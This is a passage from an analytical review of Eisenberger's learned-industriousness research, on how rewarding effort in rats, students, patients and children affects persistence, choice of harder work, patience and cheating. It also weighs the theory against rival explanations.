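Some human experiments copied the animal designs closely. In 1979 Nation, Cooney and Gartrell rewarded college students for moving a peg back and forth, some on every trial and others on half the trials, and then stopped the rewards. The students next earned a reward for every press of a button. When those rewards stopped too, the students who had been rewarded on only half the peg trials kept pressing more than the students rewarded on all of them. Eisenberger cites two later studies by Pavlik and colleagues with similar results.

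Moving a peg takes little effort, and a student who keeps pressing a button may only be waiting to see whether the rewards will return. Eisenberger and Leonard used a more demanding task in 1980. One group of students solved difficult anagrams, while a control group only read the solutions. Everyone then worked on perceptual problems that had no solution. Because skill could not improve their scores on these problems, the experimenters measured persistence.

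A third group controlled for the possibility that success alone makes people persist. Each student in it was yoked to one who was solving difficult anagrams. The yoked student got an easy anagram whenever the partner succeeded and an impossible one whenever the partner failed. The two therefore had the same run of successes and failures, but the yoked student succeeded only on easy anagrams. The students who had solved difficult anagrams later persisted longer than both the yoked students and those who had only read the words.

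The yoked comparison rules out the number of successes as the explanation, but it does not show whether solving difficult problems motivated one group or failing at impossible ones discouraged the other. The students who had only read the words also gave up sooner, although they had faced no impossible problems, which suggests that discouragement does not fully explain the difference. But they had not solved anything either, so the students with the difficult anagrams may have persisted because they had more reason to think they were good at puzzles.

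Boyagian and Nation's students solved anagrams faster after pressing a pad hard. Confidence at puzzles is less likely to explain this result, since pressing a pad doesn't teach anyone to solve anagrams. The experimenters also told the students that the anagrams belonged to a separate experiment, so the students were less likely to be trying to please the same person or follow the same instructions. But as Eisenberger describes it, the study compared only hard and light pressing, so light pressing may have lowered later effort rather than hard pressing raising it. Hard pressing may also have left the students more alert for a few minutes.

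In a 1982 study by Eisenberger, Masterson and McDermitt, students whose effort training involved more complex problems later wrote longer essays, which were also of higher quality for their length. An essay has no fixed stopping point, so its length is a reasonable sign of how much work the writer was willing to do. Its quality depends partly on ability, but solving the problems is unlikely to have taught the students to write.

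### Hospital patients and schoolchildren

Eisenberger, Heerdt and colleagues tested the method outside the laboratory in 1979. One of their experiments involved psychiatric inpatients with depression, who tended to be inactive and to give up easily. A staff psychologist first asked each patient to sort data cards, making clear that they could refuse or stop at any time. In each of four sessions, the psychologist came by every 15 minutes and thanked the patient for any new sets of cards.

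A ward attendant then asked some patients for help with cleaning and maintenance on 8 to 10 occasions. Patients in the high-effort group received the attendant's approval after finishing four or five chores, and those in the low-effort group received it after one. A third group had the usual treatment on the ward. When the psychologist asked for help with the cards again, the high-effort patients at first sorted for much longer than they had before the chores and finished many more sets. Their work declined over four sessions but stayed above that of both other groups.

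The experiment's strengths include its baseline and untreated group, the patients' freedom to refuse, and the use of ordinary work for the chores. A different member of staff also asked for and praised the card sorting. But the high-effort patients did far more chores. If patients in the low-effort group did one chore on each occasion, they did 8 to 10 in all, while the high-effort patients did between 32 and 50. Being active for longer might have helped people with depression even without praise. Testing that would have required a group that did just as many chores without approval.

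The other 1979 experiment took place in a school, with children classed as learning disabled, who often score normally on spoken intelligence tests but do poorly in class. One group earned a token for every four or five words they spelled or read correctly, and another earned one for every word. Transfer was measured with a mathematics test and a handwriting assignment, which the teacher gave and rewarded as part of the normal classroom system.

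During the 50-minute mathematics test, the teacher's aide, who did not know which group each child was in, noted for ten seconds of every minute whether each child was working. The children who had learned more words per token worked far more of the time and solved many more problems. The handwriting results were similar. The time spent working matters more than the scores because it shows that the children tried harder and did not just know more mathematics.

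The experiment compared only two groups, so it cannot rule out that getting a token for every word made children less willing to work. These children may also have had less use for the tokens offered in mathematics if they had already collected plenty. Either possibility would still matter to a teacher deciding how freely to give rewards, but neither would mean that the other children had become more industrious.

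### Independent support and missing evidence

Several laboratories obtained positive results, but most of the independent ones (Wenrich, Woods and Brooks, Amsel's group and Pavlik) varied the same thing, which was how many responses or trials went unrewarded. Eisenberger's distinctive claim is that rewarding any kind of effort, including force, accuracy and hard thinking, increases later persistence. Nearly all the evidence for that claim comes from Eisenberger and close colleagues. The main exception is Boyagian and Nation's experiment with hand pressure. It would therefore be more useful for other laboratories to replicate the yoked lever-force experiment than to show again that rats persist after intermittent reward.

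Almost all the subjects were rats or people, so the range of species is narrow too. The rats mostly switched between pressing a lever and running down a runway for food. The human tasks were more varied, and the carry-over from ward chores to card sorting or from spelling to mathematics is harder to dismiss as habit. But most of the human experiments tested transfer soon after training. The effect in patients had begun to fade by the fourth session, and Wong and Amsel's evidence of an effect lasting for months comes from one group of rats and one part of their behaviour.

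The reporting makes it hard to judge how large any of these effects are. Eisenberger's review describes differences as "substantially greater" or just "greater", and gives no sample sizes for the experiments with students, patients and children. The rat studies that report group sizes often had around ten animals per group. With groups that small, the studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate the true effect. Psychologists at the time also did not register their measures and analyses in advance, so a reader cannot tell how many other comparisons the researchers tried. Rashotte's two failures and the null result of Young and colleagues show that some negative findings were published, but Eisenberger's review does not discuss them.

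Research on mental training gives another reason to expect modest effects. *Training Willpower* reviews 16 meta-analyses of programmes in which people repeatedly practised memory, attention or self-restraint tasks. Ten found significant improvement on similar tasks, but only four found it on dissimilar ones, and the benefits generally did not extend to everyday activities. These programmes aimed to improve mental abilities, whereas Eisenberger rewarded people for working hard and tested whether they became more willing to do so. Willingness may transfer more easily than skill, since a person can try harder at a task without having learned anything about it.

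## Choosing harder work for a larger reward

A rat that keeps pressing a lever after the food stops may have become more willing to work, or it may just expect the food to return. Letting the rat choose between a hard option and an easy one, both of which still produce food, removes much of this ambiguity. A rat that has tried both options many times already knows what to expect from each. If it chooses the harder one more often after training on some other task, the work has most likely become less unpleasant relative to the value of the food.

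Eisenberger used such choices to study self-control of effort, which means choosing more work for a larger reward over less work for a smaller one. Most research on self-control has instead tested whether people and animals will wait for a larger reward. Outside the laboratory, the larger reward often takes work as well as time, and the work is also a deterrent. In 1986, when Grossbard and Mazur added a response requirement to the delay, pigeons chose the large reward less often. Mischel and Staub had found much the same with children in 1965.

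Choice tests also help separate willingness to work from appetite. *Training Willpower* describes an experiment by John Salamone and colleagues in which rats could press a lever for food they liked or eat ordinary chow without working. They normally pressed often and ate little chow. After the researchers depleted dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation, the rats pressed much less and ate more chow. If the box had contained only a lever, they might have seemed uninterested in food. In *Willingness to work for sucrose*, healthy mice pressed a lever for a strong sugar solution as the work required increased, and how much they pressed depended on whether they could get a weaker solution more easily.

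### Rats at a stiff lever

In 1989 Eisenberger, Weier, Masterson and Theis gave rats a choice between two compartments. A rat could earn two pellets by pressing a lever hard in one compartment or one pellet by pressing lightly in the other. The rats made eight choices per session and had enough sessions to learn both options thoroughly.

The rats then spent 18 days in a runway. One group earned a pellet for every round trip. A second group started with the same requirement, but it rose until each pellet took five round trips. Two yoked groups received free pellets in the runway at the same intervals as the working rats.

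When they returned to the levers, the rats that had made five trips per pellet chose the stiff lever much more often than they had at baseline. The other three groups' choices did not change. The experimenters made all the rats sample both levers during the tests, so none could overlook the easy lever or forget how large a reward the stiff one gave.

The five-trip rats rose above their own baseline while the others did not change, so the result cannot come from easy food making the other rats lazier. It also cannot come from the long waits between pellets, since one yoked group had waited just as long. The result confirmed the prediction whose failure would have most damaged the theory. The rats were not simply repeating a habit, because the training had required many trips and the test required force. They behaved as if k, from the earlier pellet example, had fallen.

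The difference lasted through 12 test sessions, and Eisenberger calls it resilient, but *Training Willpower* places all 12 sessions on the same day. If so, the effect lasted for 96 choices, but the study doesn't show whether it would last overnight. Fitness might also explain the difference, because the five-trip rats had run much further than the others, and a fitter rat may find a stiff lever less tiring.

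A second version of the experiment makes fitness a less likely explanation. The rats first chose between a larger and a smaller amount of free food, and they all came to prefer the larger. They then had runway training like that in the first version, after which the experimenters added periodic electric shocks to the compartment with more food. The rats that had made five trips per pellet kept choosing that compartment for 12 sessions, while the rats in the other groups strongly preferred the smaller meal without shocks. Fitness might help a rat press a lever, but it is hard to see how it would make a rat more willing to accept shocks for extra food.

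The shock version, though, is weaker evidence about effort, because enduring pain is not obviously work. The shocks were also new to these rats, so unlike the first set, they did not know both options before the test. Amsel's later theory explains the result at least as well. In that theory, an animal that learns to persist through one kind of disruption becomes better at persisting through others, whether or not it has to work harder.

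*Training Willpower* describes the exercise experiment by Laurence and colleagues as a replication of the 1989 result, which overstates the resemblance. The rats in the exercise experiment got no food for running in the ball, and they chose the larger reward more often even when no barrier blocked it. A fair test of willingness to climb would need groups that choose the larger reward equally often when there is no barrier.

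### Children copying nonsense words

In *Effort Training Increases Generalized Self-Control*, Eisenberger, Mitchell and Masterson (1985) adapted the choice test for 46 second- and third-graders. A child could copy nonsense words for a larger payment or sit for a smaller one. Both options took the same amount of time, so impatience gave a child no reason to avoid copying. All the children did some copying at the start, so they knew how tedious it was and that they could do it.

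On three consecutive days, some of the children then earned money for doing hard versions of tasks that involved counting objects, remembering pictures and matching shapes. Others earned the same amount for easy versions, and a third group had no training. When the children faced the original choice again, those trained on the hard versions chose to copy more often than before. The other two groups kept their earlier preferences.

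The equal pay rules out the explanation that the children in the high-effort group had earned less and needed the money more. Matching shapes is also unlikely to have made anyone better at copying nonsense. But the children may have learned what the adults running the study wanted. A child who has spent three days earning money for hard work could reasonably conclude that these adults approve of hard work, and choose the copying to please them, while a child paid for very little effort could conclude that very little was enough. The children with no training had no chance to draw either conclusion, and they did not change, as this explanation predicts.

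The 1989 experiment is better evidence on this point because rats do not seek the experimenter's approval. With children, a stranger could run the second choice test and let them choose in private. If the trained children still chose the copying, a wish for approval would be a less plausible explanation.

An experiment from outside Eisenberger's group shows that choosing the harder option depends heavily on whether people know what the options pay. Tajima (2014), in *Schedule Thinning Increases Generalized Preference for High-Cost High-Reward Behavior*, had 24 Japanese students choose repeatedly between two coloured buttons on a screen. A green button gave one point, worth one yen, at every touch, and a yellow button occasionally gave 18. For one group, the yellow button paid at every ninth choice from the start. For another, it paid at the first choice, then after two more, then after three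 more, and so on up to nine. For the last group, one yellow choice was always enough, but the students had to leave a growing number of trials between yellow choices.

All the students then chose between a red button that gave one point every time and a blue one that gave 18 points for every nine choices. Choosing only blue would earn twice as much as choosing only red. The students whose work requirement had risen step by step chose blue on 66% of trials, compared with 11% for those who had faced the full requirement from the start and 22% for those who had faced growing intervals.

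This looks like Eisenberger's result, but the students had to discover the rewards for themselves. Five of the eight who faced the full requirement from the start never earned a reward from the yellow button, so they had no reason to expect much from a blue one that also seemed to give nothing. Tajima doubts that the sensation of effort played any part, since touching one button takes as much force as touching another. Tajima suggests that going without points had itself become attractive because a large reward had followed it, or that the students had worked out a rule that an unrewarding button eventually gives a large reward. Eisenberger's rats and children had far less to work out, because they had already sampled both options at length.

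### Working and waiting

Hard work usually takes longer than easy work, so training in effort might be training in patience. Eisenberger and Adornetto tested this with children in 1986 by varying effort and delay separately. Some children did demanding tasks and others easy ones, and within each group some received their reward soon and others after a long delay. The experimenters then tested whether the children would work for a larger reward and whether they would wait for one.

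Demanding tasks made the children more willing to work, and long delays made them more willing to wait. Neither kind of training measurably affected the other kind of choice.

The results with rats fit this pattern. In the 1989 experiment, long waits for free food did not make rats choose the stiff lever more often. In a 1982 experiment by Eisenberger, Masterson and Lowman, long delays between food deliveries made rats more willing to wait for a larger reward, but having to make many responses per reward did not. Tajima's growing intervals likewise did little to get students to choose the button that required more effort, although students who faced them earned a reward on 43% of their yellow choices, compared with 14% for those with the growing work requirement.

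Under Amsel's later theory, getting used to long waits should also make an animal more willing to work, so the separation between effort and waiting is a problem for the theory. Eisenberger concludes that willingness to work harder for a larger reward depends largely on a history of working for reward, while patience depends largely on a history of waiting.

This is also a problem for the idea that willpower is a single ability that people can build up. *Training Willpower* describes a prominent version of this idea, the strength model, which compares self-control to a muscle and predicts that exercising it in one area will improve it in unrelated areas. If so, children who had practised waiting should have become at least a little more willing to do tedious work. Eisenberger expected people to differ according to what they had practised. Someone used to late rewards that took little effort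 would wait for a larger reward but turn it down if it took hard work. Someone used to quick rewards for hard work would work hard for a larger reward but turn it down if it meant waiting.

If Eisenberger is right, how long a child will wait for a second sweet is a poor predictor of whether the child will finish a dull worksheet. A teacher who wants to encourage both patience and effort would have to reward children for waiting and for working hard. Many goals, such as a university degree, require both years of waiting and a lot of work, and a student could fail by being unwilling to wait or unwilling to work.

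But the evidence does not rule out a general trait of willpower. A few days of training may be too short for a small effect on the other kind of choice to show up, and all the experiments that compared the two directly came from one laboratory. Practising one skill can also fail to improve another even when both depend on the same talent. A few French lessons will not improve anyone's Japanese, but people who learn one language easily may well find the other easier too. Similarly, some children could be born with or develop a temperament that helps with both work and waiting, even if practice at one does nothing for the other.

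Pigeons can evidently weigh work against waiting when they choose, even if they learn to tolerate each separately. In *Choice between delayed reinforcers and fixed‐ratio schedules requiring forceful responding*, Mazur and Kralik let pigeons choose between pecking a stiff key for food and waiting for it. They adjusted the wait several times a session until the birds chose the two about equally often. The length of the wait at that point is a measure of how aversive the pecking was. Experience could still change how aversive work is without changing how aversive waiting is, or the reverse.

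### Cheating as the easier option

Cheating often gets the same reward as honest work for less effort. Eisenberger therefore expected that people who found effort less unpleasant would cheat less, and tested this with Masterson in 1983. One group of college students solved difficult mathematics and perceptual problems, a second solved easier versions, and a third had no training.

The students then tried anagrams that were almost impossible to solve in the time allowed. The experimenters told them to work silently, on the pretext that speaking interfered with the task. When the time for each anagram ran out, the students saw the answer and marked a plus sign if they had found it or a zero if they had not. They never had to produce a solution, so they could easily lie. Most claimed successes they were very unlikely to have had, but the students who had solved the difficult problems made fewer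 false claims than the other two groups.

The result does not fit the theory neatly. Students could cheat on an anagram only after the time for working on it had ended, so lying did not save any effort. More effort would hardly have helped either, because the anagrams were nearly impossible. A student who planned to cheat could have saved effort by not trying, but the number of false claims does not show who tried. Eisenberger suggests that people who mind effort less concentrate on the work and dwell less on the reward, which makes a dishonest shortcut less tempting. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test this additional step.

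The theory itself also has a problem, because it leaves Hull's law intact when rewards are equal. Even an industrious student should therefore prefer to cheat if cheating brings the same reward for less effort. Effort training can only reduce the advantage of cheating, so something else, such as conscience, fear of exposure or the pleasure of solving the problem, has to outweigh the advantage that remains.

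The 1985 experiment by Eisenberger and Shank fits the theory better, because students could cheat instead of continuing to work on the anagrams. The experimenters split the students at the median score on a work-ethic questionnaire, and hard training reliably delayed cheating only among those with a weak work ethic. Students with a strong work ethic already held out for a long time, so there may have been little room for training to increase it.

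But the time before cheating measures both persistence and honesty. A student who cheats after five minutes has tried for longer than one who cheats after two, but both have cheated. The 1983 count of false claims is a better measure of honesty than the 1985 delay, which better measures willingness to keep working.

Research on ambition gives some support to Eisenberger's distinction between minding effort less and wanting success more. Eisenberger cites two studies, one of children and one of college students, in which those with a strong need for achievement cheated more. In the study of children, by Mischel and Gilligan, those who were good at waiting for rewards cheated less. So it seems that a strong desire to succeed can make cheating more tempting, while willingness to work and wait for success can make it less tempting. Patience and self-control of effort appear to have separate origins,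 so people may become honest in more than one way.

Fatigue would tend to work against these results. The students with the difficult problems had presumably done the most tiring work, and the strength model predicts that people who have just exerted self-control will have less of it for the next task, so these students should have cheated more. *Training Willpower* acknowledges that researchers dispute whether this after-effect is real, but even if it is, it cannot explain the lower rate of cheating. Fatigue can also affect choices about effort. In *Fatigue modulates dopamine availability and promotes flexible choice reversals during decision making*, mice ran on a treadmill for 40 minutes before choosing whether to climb a barrier for a larger serving of sweetened milk, and fatigue led them to reverse some of their choices. If tired animals avoid work, fatigue in Eisenberger's choice experiments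 would have made the benefit of training look smaller than it was.

Some false claims may have been honest mistakes. Ethical Systems' *Cheating & Honesty* notes that researchers generally consider workplace behavior dishonest only if it is intended to deceive, and a plus sign on an answer sheet does not prove intent. A student who was close to a solution might see the answer and sincerely believe they had been about to find it. In Preston and Wegner's handgrip experiment, people wrongly remembered solving anagrams that their partners had solved. But such mistakes would explain the difference between the groups only if difficult training made people better at judging their own success.

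The students' suspicions and expectations are more serious problems. Students who had just struggled with hard problems may have regarded failure at hard anagrams as normal and felt no shame in writing a zero, while those who had just solved easy problems may have thought the experimenter expected success, and claimed it. The difficult problems may also have led students to believe that the experimenter took accuracy seriously and would check their answers. Students who found the anagrams suspiciously hard might have guessed that the real test was of honesty. Students with no training also cheated more than the high-effort group, so a run of easy successes cannot be the whole explanation. But they had no experience of a demanding experimenter either, which might explain their cheating.

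To separate these explanations, researchers could have students do the difficult problems for one experimenter and the anagrams for another, in what the students believed was an unrelated study. Boyagian and Nation took this precaution in their pad-pressing experiment. Another group could get equally difficult problems but no reward for solving them. If that group cheated as little as the rewarded one, exposure to high standards would explain the result better than a change in the reward value of effort.

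## What widens or narrows the transfer of effort

Having a second experimenter set the anagrams would give students less reason to please the first, but according to the theory, it should also weaken the transfer itself. Eisenberger proposed that effort gains its reward value in a particular context, and that this gain carries over to a new situation to the extent that the two share features, such as the same adult, the same room or a similar task. In the pellet example, k falls most where conditions resemble those in which hard work was rewarded.

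The theory therefore predicts that transfer will be broad but uneven. This fits everyday life, since hardly anyone works equally hard at everything, but it also gives defenders of the theory another way to explain away a failure to transfer. The prediction is more useful when experimenters vary one feature that should widen or narrow transfer and hold the rest constant. Eisenberger's group did this with the kind of effort they rewarded, the variety of training tasks, the person who set the task, and the words children used to describe their training.

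### Speed and accuracy

Effort should carry over most strongly to whatever aspect of performance earned the reward. Eisenberger drew here on the psychologist Frank Logan, who held that animals learn which aspects of their performance, such as speed, bring more reward.

The 1984 experiment with learning-disabled children fits this prediction, since rewards for accurate reading made their later work more accurate and rewards for fast reading made it faster. The reading was monotonous, while the drawing and storytelling that followed were presumably more fun. A third group earned points just for finishing, so neither reading practice nor rewards alone explain the difference.

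If the training had simply made the children keener to work, those rewarded for accuracy and those rewarded for speed should all have become both faster and more accurate. But a child who hurries makes more mistakes, so some of the children may have been trying harder in general and putting the extra effort into whichever of the two the adults had seemed to care about.

The theory also predicts some carry-over from one aspect to the other, because the sensations of effort partly overlap. Eisenberger does not report whether the children who read for speed became more accurate than those who only had to finish. The rats' choice of the stiff lever after runway training is better evidence on this point.

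A teacher's choice of what to reward can affect students' work beyond that lesson. Prizes for finishing worksheets quickly might lead students to work faster in other subjects too, but no more carefully.

### Variety of training tasks

In their 1982 essay study, Eisenberger, Masterson and McDermitt also varied the mix of training tasks. They gave female college students the same total number of problems, which were all anagrams, all mathematics problems, all perceptual problems or a mixture of the three. Students trained on a mixture of hard problems then wrote the longest essays, and the best for their length.

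Eisenberger's explanation is that a student who has earned reward for hard work on three kinds of problem associates effort with more cues, so a new task is more likely to share some of them. The 1982 paper also suggested that variety might lead students to form a general rule that academic tasks demand hard work. Essay length can't distinguish between these explanations, because a student who minds effort less and a student who thinks the experimenter expects more would both write longer essays.

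In *The Effects of Effort Training Over Time Using Two Different Training Methods*, Forer (1987) found a modest effect that varied between experiments. In the variety study, students wrote an average of 103 words after hard training and 93 after easy training. In another part of the research, all the students trained on a single kind of task, after first writing a similar essay so that the experimenters could measure how wordy they normally were. Hard training then made no difference, with averages of 98 words after hard problems and 97 after easy ones. When the experimenters repeated the procedure without the first essay, the averages were 110 after hard problems and 85 after easy ones.

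A single kind of hard task produced a gap of 25 words, larger than the gap in the variety study, so variety evidently isn't necessary for transfer. It may help most when people already have a settled way of doing the transfer task, as the students did once they had written an essay.

Forer suggests that people's past experience with a task can limit how much new training affects their performance. If so, effort training would have the least effect on the tasks people do most often, such as homework. But the depressed patients had already sorted cards before their training, and the children in the 1985 choice experiment had already copied nonsense words. Both groups did more of the same task after training. Perhaps students who had just written one essay had little enthusiasm for another, even if training had made them more industrious.

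### Who sets the task

Stimulus control means that learned behaviour depends on cues that were present when it earned reward. A dog that gets scraps from only one member of the family soon begs only from that person. If effort is under stimulus control, people should work harder around someone who has regularly rewarded hard work.

In 1983, Eisenberger, McDermitt, Masterson and Over tested whether college students would work harder on a new task for an experimenter who had previously required more effort. Two experimenters took turns showing each student pairs of cartoon drawings that differed in small ways. One always required the student to find five differences, and the other required only one. One of them then asked the student to write a short essay. Students wrote an average of 102 words for the demanding experimenter and 75 for the lenient one, according to Forer, and the longer essays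 were also better for their length.

Every student had done the same mixture of hard and easy problems, and only the person asking for the essay varied, so practice, tiredness and confidence cannot explain the difference. Most experiments on transfer control for these factors less well because one group does hard work and another does easy work.

It is less clear what the students had learned about the two experimenters. Effort may have felt less unpleasant when the demanding experimenter asked for it, as the theory holds, or the students may only have known that this person had high standards. To separate these explanations, the demanding experimenter could ask for the essay but say that someone else would collect and read it. The experimenter's standards would then matter less, but the experimenter would still be present as a cue.

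The experiment also had no neutral third person, so it doesn't show whether one experimenter raised the students' effort or the other lowered it. The midpoint of the two averages is about 88 words. If untrained students would have written that much for a stranger, the training produced no overall gain and only made effort depend on who was asking.

In other experiments, effort carried over to new people or places, as it did for Boyagian and Nation's students, the psychiatric patients and the hopper-fed rats. None of these subjects had learned to tell a demanding source of reward from a lenient one. The cartoon task taught this distinction because the lenient person rewarded even easy work. A new person need not prevent transfer, but repeated contrast between a demanding person and a lenient one can narrow it considerably.

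Eisenberger extends the point to parents, friends and teachers. A parent who consistently rewards hard work becomes a cue for it, while a permissive parent becomes a cue for taking it easy. A child with one strict teacher among several lenient ones is much like the students with the cartoons, and may learn to work hard only for that teacher.

### How children describe their training

People can also treat two tasks as alike because they put them in the same category. A child who thinks of both a memory game and long division as school work can connect them in a way that a rat could not. Eisenberger expected training to transfer more widely if it was described in broad terms.

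In a 1990 experiment, preadolescent children were paid for remembering pictures. One group had to remember only a few, and three groups had to remember many. Two of these three also learned to comment on their results, first aloud and then silently. After a success, children in one group told themselves that they did well at remembering pictures when they tried hard. Children in the other said, "When I try hard, I do well in all my school work." After a failure, both groups blamed a lack of effort, with the first again referring only to remembering pictures and the second to all their school work.

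The children then chose between writing many nonsense words for a large reward and writing few for a small one. Those who had learned the broad statement chose the harder option more often than each of the other three groups. The comparison with the narrow-statement group is the important one because both groups had done the same hard task and learned to credit their successes to effort, and they differed only in how widely they applied the lesson.

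However, the broad statement also carries a moral message, so children who have repeated to an adult that hard work helps in everything may feel that they ought to choose the harder task when the same study offers one. A belief that effort leads to success is a less likely explanation, since copying nonsense words takes little skill and the children knew the reward for each option. Eisenberger reports only that the group given the broad statement did better than the others, not whether the group that remembered many pictures without any statement did better than the group that remembered few. He also lists the study as an unpublished manuscript, which makes it the weakest evidence of the four experiments.

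### A failed test in schools

Forer tried to combine variety and cues in a study of 96 Grade 8 pupils at three middle schools. On one day, each pupil did sums, map searches and word puzzles that were either all hard or all easy. For example, a hard sum involved adding two six-digit numbers mentally, while an easy one used two-digit numbers. On another day, every pupil did both hard and easy tangrams, puzzles in which flat pieces must exactly fill an outline.

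The cue was where the problems came from. Half were in a black binder marked as the student's questions, and half were in a white folder marked as the examiner's. On the tangram day, one held only hard puzzles and the other only easy ones. At the end of the second session, pupils got a question about how teachers could get students to work harder, on a sheet from either the binder or the folder.

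The theory predicts that pupils will write longer and better answers when the sheet comes from a source of hard problems. Pupils wrote about 50 words on average when that source had held hard problems on both days, and about 60 when it had held easy problems on both days. Forer's judges also rated the answers of the easy-problem group more highly. Neither difference was statistically significant. Pupils whose source had held hard problems on one day and easy problems on the other wrote about 74 words. The theory does not predict this result, which suggests that chance variation was large.

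As intended, the hard set of sums, maps and words took longer, averaging 23 minutes against 8 for the easy set. But pupils averaged 4.7 errors on the hard sums and 0.7 on the easy ones, and those who made more errors tended to write less. The theory requires effort to end in reward, so some of these pupils may have learned instead that hard work leads to being told they are wrong. A binder is also a far less striking cue than a person. When asked afterwards, more than a quarter of pupils did not mention that one set of tangrams had been harder.

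The study is therefore only weak evidence against the theory. It also can't show whether variety helps, because every pupil had varied training. But it does suggest that half an hour or so of hard problems won't reliably make schoolchildren work harder. Forer called the effects of effort training fragile, and noted that earlier research had covered younger children and adults but not adolescents.

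### Three meanings of "domain-general"

A domain-general disposition is a tendency that shows across unrelated tasks and settings, including ones that were absent from training. Applied to effort, the phrase can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others:

- **Average carry-over:** after training, a person works harder than before on new tasks, averaged over the settings in which those tasks arise.
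- **Carry-over regardless of cue:** the person works harder on new tasks in every setting, whoever is asking and whatever the surroundings.
- **A stable trait:** the person works harder than other people in most settings, and still does so months or years later.

Suppose a student has spent a year with a strict teacher who rewards hard work and a lenient one who accepts anything. Both teachers then assign a kind of task the student has never done. The table gives invented figures for how many minutes the student actually works in an hour.

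| | For the strict teacher | For the lenient teacher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before the year | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Student after the year | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Classmates after the year, first case | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Classmates after the year, second case | 30 | 30 | 30 |

This student shows carry-over on average, because the average has risen from 20 minutes to 30, but the whole gain comes from one teacher. In a school with one strict teacher and five lenient ones, the same student would average only about 23 minutes. A rise in the average is therefore a poor guide to how hard the student will work for a particular new teacher. According to the theory, that depends on which of the two teachers the new one resembles.

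The student fails the second test, since the year with the strict teacher has changed nothing in the lenient teacher's lessons. Eisenberger never claimed that effort carries over regardless of cue, and the cartoon experiment is direct evidence that it does not. That experiment also does not show that effort carries over on average, because it had no baseline. Evidence for an average gain comes from experiments that compared trained subjects with their own earlier work or with an untrained group, and even those usually tested only one or two new tasks.

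Whether the student has a stable trait depends on how long the classmates work. If they work 30 minutes for the strict teacher and 10 for the lenient one, and the student works longer than they do for both, the student could well be industrious by any ordinary standard, and is idle for the lenient teacher only in comparison with the student's other lessons. If the student works longer than the classmates for one teacher but less for the other, and on average works no more than they do, it would be misleading to call the student industrious.

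A trait also has to last, and it may come from temperament instead of training, as the smokers' persistence may have. Conversely, if a school trained all its pupils equally well, their average level of the trait could rise while the differences between them stayed the same.

Eisenberger claims only that people are moderately consistent in how hard they work across time and situations. The evidence he cites includes studies by Greenberg and by Merrens and Garrett, in which people who scored higher on work-ethic questionnaires persisted longer at simple, repetitive tasks. These studies link what people say about work to how long they persist on one occasion. Researchers would have firmer evidence of a trait if they measured how hard the same people worked for several teachers or employers, and did so again a year later. To show that rewarded effort had produced the trait, they would also have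 to assign some of those people at random to long and varied effort training.

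## Other explanations of the same results

Even if such effort training made people more industrious, the result would not show what the training had changed. Effort might have become less unpleasant, as Eisenberger thought. People might also have got used to going unrewarded, learned that rewards usually take a lot of work, gained confidence, or come to care more about the rewards. Psychologists have proposed each of these explanations, and more than one could be true.

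### Getting used to going unrewarded

Amsel's original theory of frustration extends easily to new tasks. A rat that has learned at a lever to keep going when frustrated should also keep running when food stops in a runway. Eisenberger cites a 1965 experiment by Brown and Logan that fits this account. All their rats found food after every run in a black alley, and some also ran in a white alley where only some runs led to food. After the food stopped, the rats that had also run in the white alley ran faster in the black one than the others did.

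Wong proposed that such animals learn a broader readiness to keep trying when they expect frustration. In Wong's view, an animal that expects frustration is in conflict over whether to set out, and the habit of trying resolves the conflict. In the experiment with four lever requirements, the groups differed most clearly at the start of the runway, which fits Wong's proposal but which Eisenberger's theory does not explain. If running had simply become less unpleasant, the difference should have lasted for the whole length of the runway.

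The yoked lever-force experiment is the main evidence against both Amsel's original theory and Wong's. Rats at the stiff lever went unrewarded no more often than their partners at the light lever, yet they ran more afterwards. Eisenberger adds that frustration does not readily explain why children rewarded for accurate reading later became more accurate but not faster, unless frustration over mistakes feels quite different from frustration over slowness. He also argues that frustration can't explain why students wrote more for the demanding experimenter. This objection is weaker, because persistence learned through frustration could also depend on who is present.

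Amsel's wider theory of 1972 holds that animals get used to disruptions of many kinds. It can explain the force experiment if a stiff lever counts as a disruption. In 1982, Chen and Amsel found that rats that had got used to electric shocks later persisted longer after food stopped. Amsel's theory explains this too, but Eisenberger's predicts it only if getting used to shocks takes deliberate effort.

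In the broadest version of Amsel's theory, coping with any obstacle to reward prepares an animal to cope with any other. This version still does not easily explain why long waits failed to make rats more willing to work. Amsel could reply that the rats waiting for free food were not doing anything that a wait could disrupt. But the children in the 1986 experiment did tasks before they waited, and waiting did not make them measurably more willing to work either.

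A defender of Amsel could still say that waiting and straining are too different for one to prepare an animal for the other. With that restriction, Amsel's theory becomes hard to tell apart from Eisenberger's. In both, reward makes hard work less of an obstacle, and the change spreads to work that feels similar.

### Learning that rewards take work

Mowrer and Jones suggested in 1945 that a rat that must press nine times for a pellet comes to treat nine presses as a single act. By this count, a rat that presses 90 times after the food stops has made only ten acts before giving up. The psychologist Howard Rachlin suggested to Eisenberger in 1990 that animals might form a general concept that reward takes sustained activity. An animal with this concept would persist longer at any new task before concluding that no reward was coming.

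Eisenberger accepted that rules of this kind may add to the effect of effort training, but pointed to two results the rules do not explain. The rats at the stiff lever needed no more presses or time than their partners, so they had no extra chance to learn about sustained activity. And the rats and children in the choice experiments already knew what each option required and what reward it gave.

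A broader rule, such as "rewards take hard work", would explain the stiff-lever results but not the rats' choices. A general belief about work and reward could not add to what the rats already knew about familiar levers. The runway had not taught them that harder work brings greater rewards either, because the number of trips required for each pellet had risen from one to five.

The children in the choice experiment may have learned a rule about what to do, such as "choose the harder task", from adults who paid them for hard work. Eisenberger's objection would not apply to such a rule, because people can follow it without weighing up the rewards, as when someone always takes the stairs. If the children had learned this rule, they should have chosen to copy nonsense words even when sitting still paid the same, whereas Eisenberger's theory predicts that they would have sat still. His review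 describes no test with equal pay after effort training.

*Training Willpower* restates learned industriousness as the claim that the feeling of effort raises the expectation of a large reward. This version is close to rule learning, and the choice experiments count against it too, because the rats already knew how large each reward would be. Eisenberger's own claim, that effort becomes less unpleasant, fits the evidence better.

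### Confidence

Albert Bandura held that self-efficacy, people's confidence that they can do what a task requires, strongly influences which activities they choose, how hard they try and how long they persist. Success at difficult tasks raises this confidence, and the gain can extend to other situations. This would explain why students who had solved difficult anagrams kept working at impossible problems. It also fits Mischel and Staub's 1965 study, in which children who generally expected to succeed were more likely to choose a difficult problem for a large reward over a small immediate reward. Eisenberger acknowledged that theories based on conditioning do not explain this kind of link.

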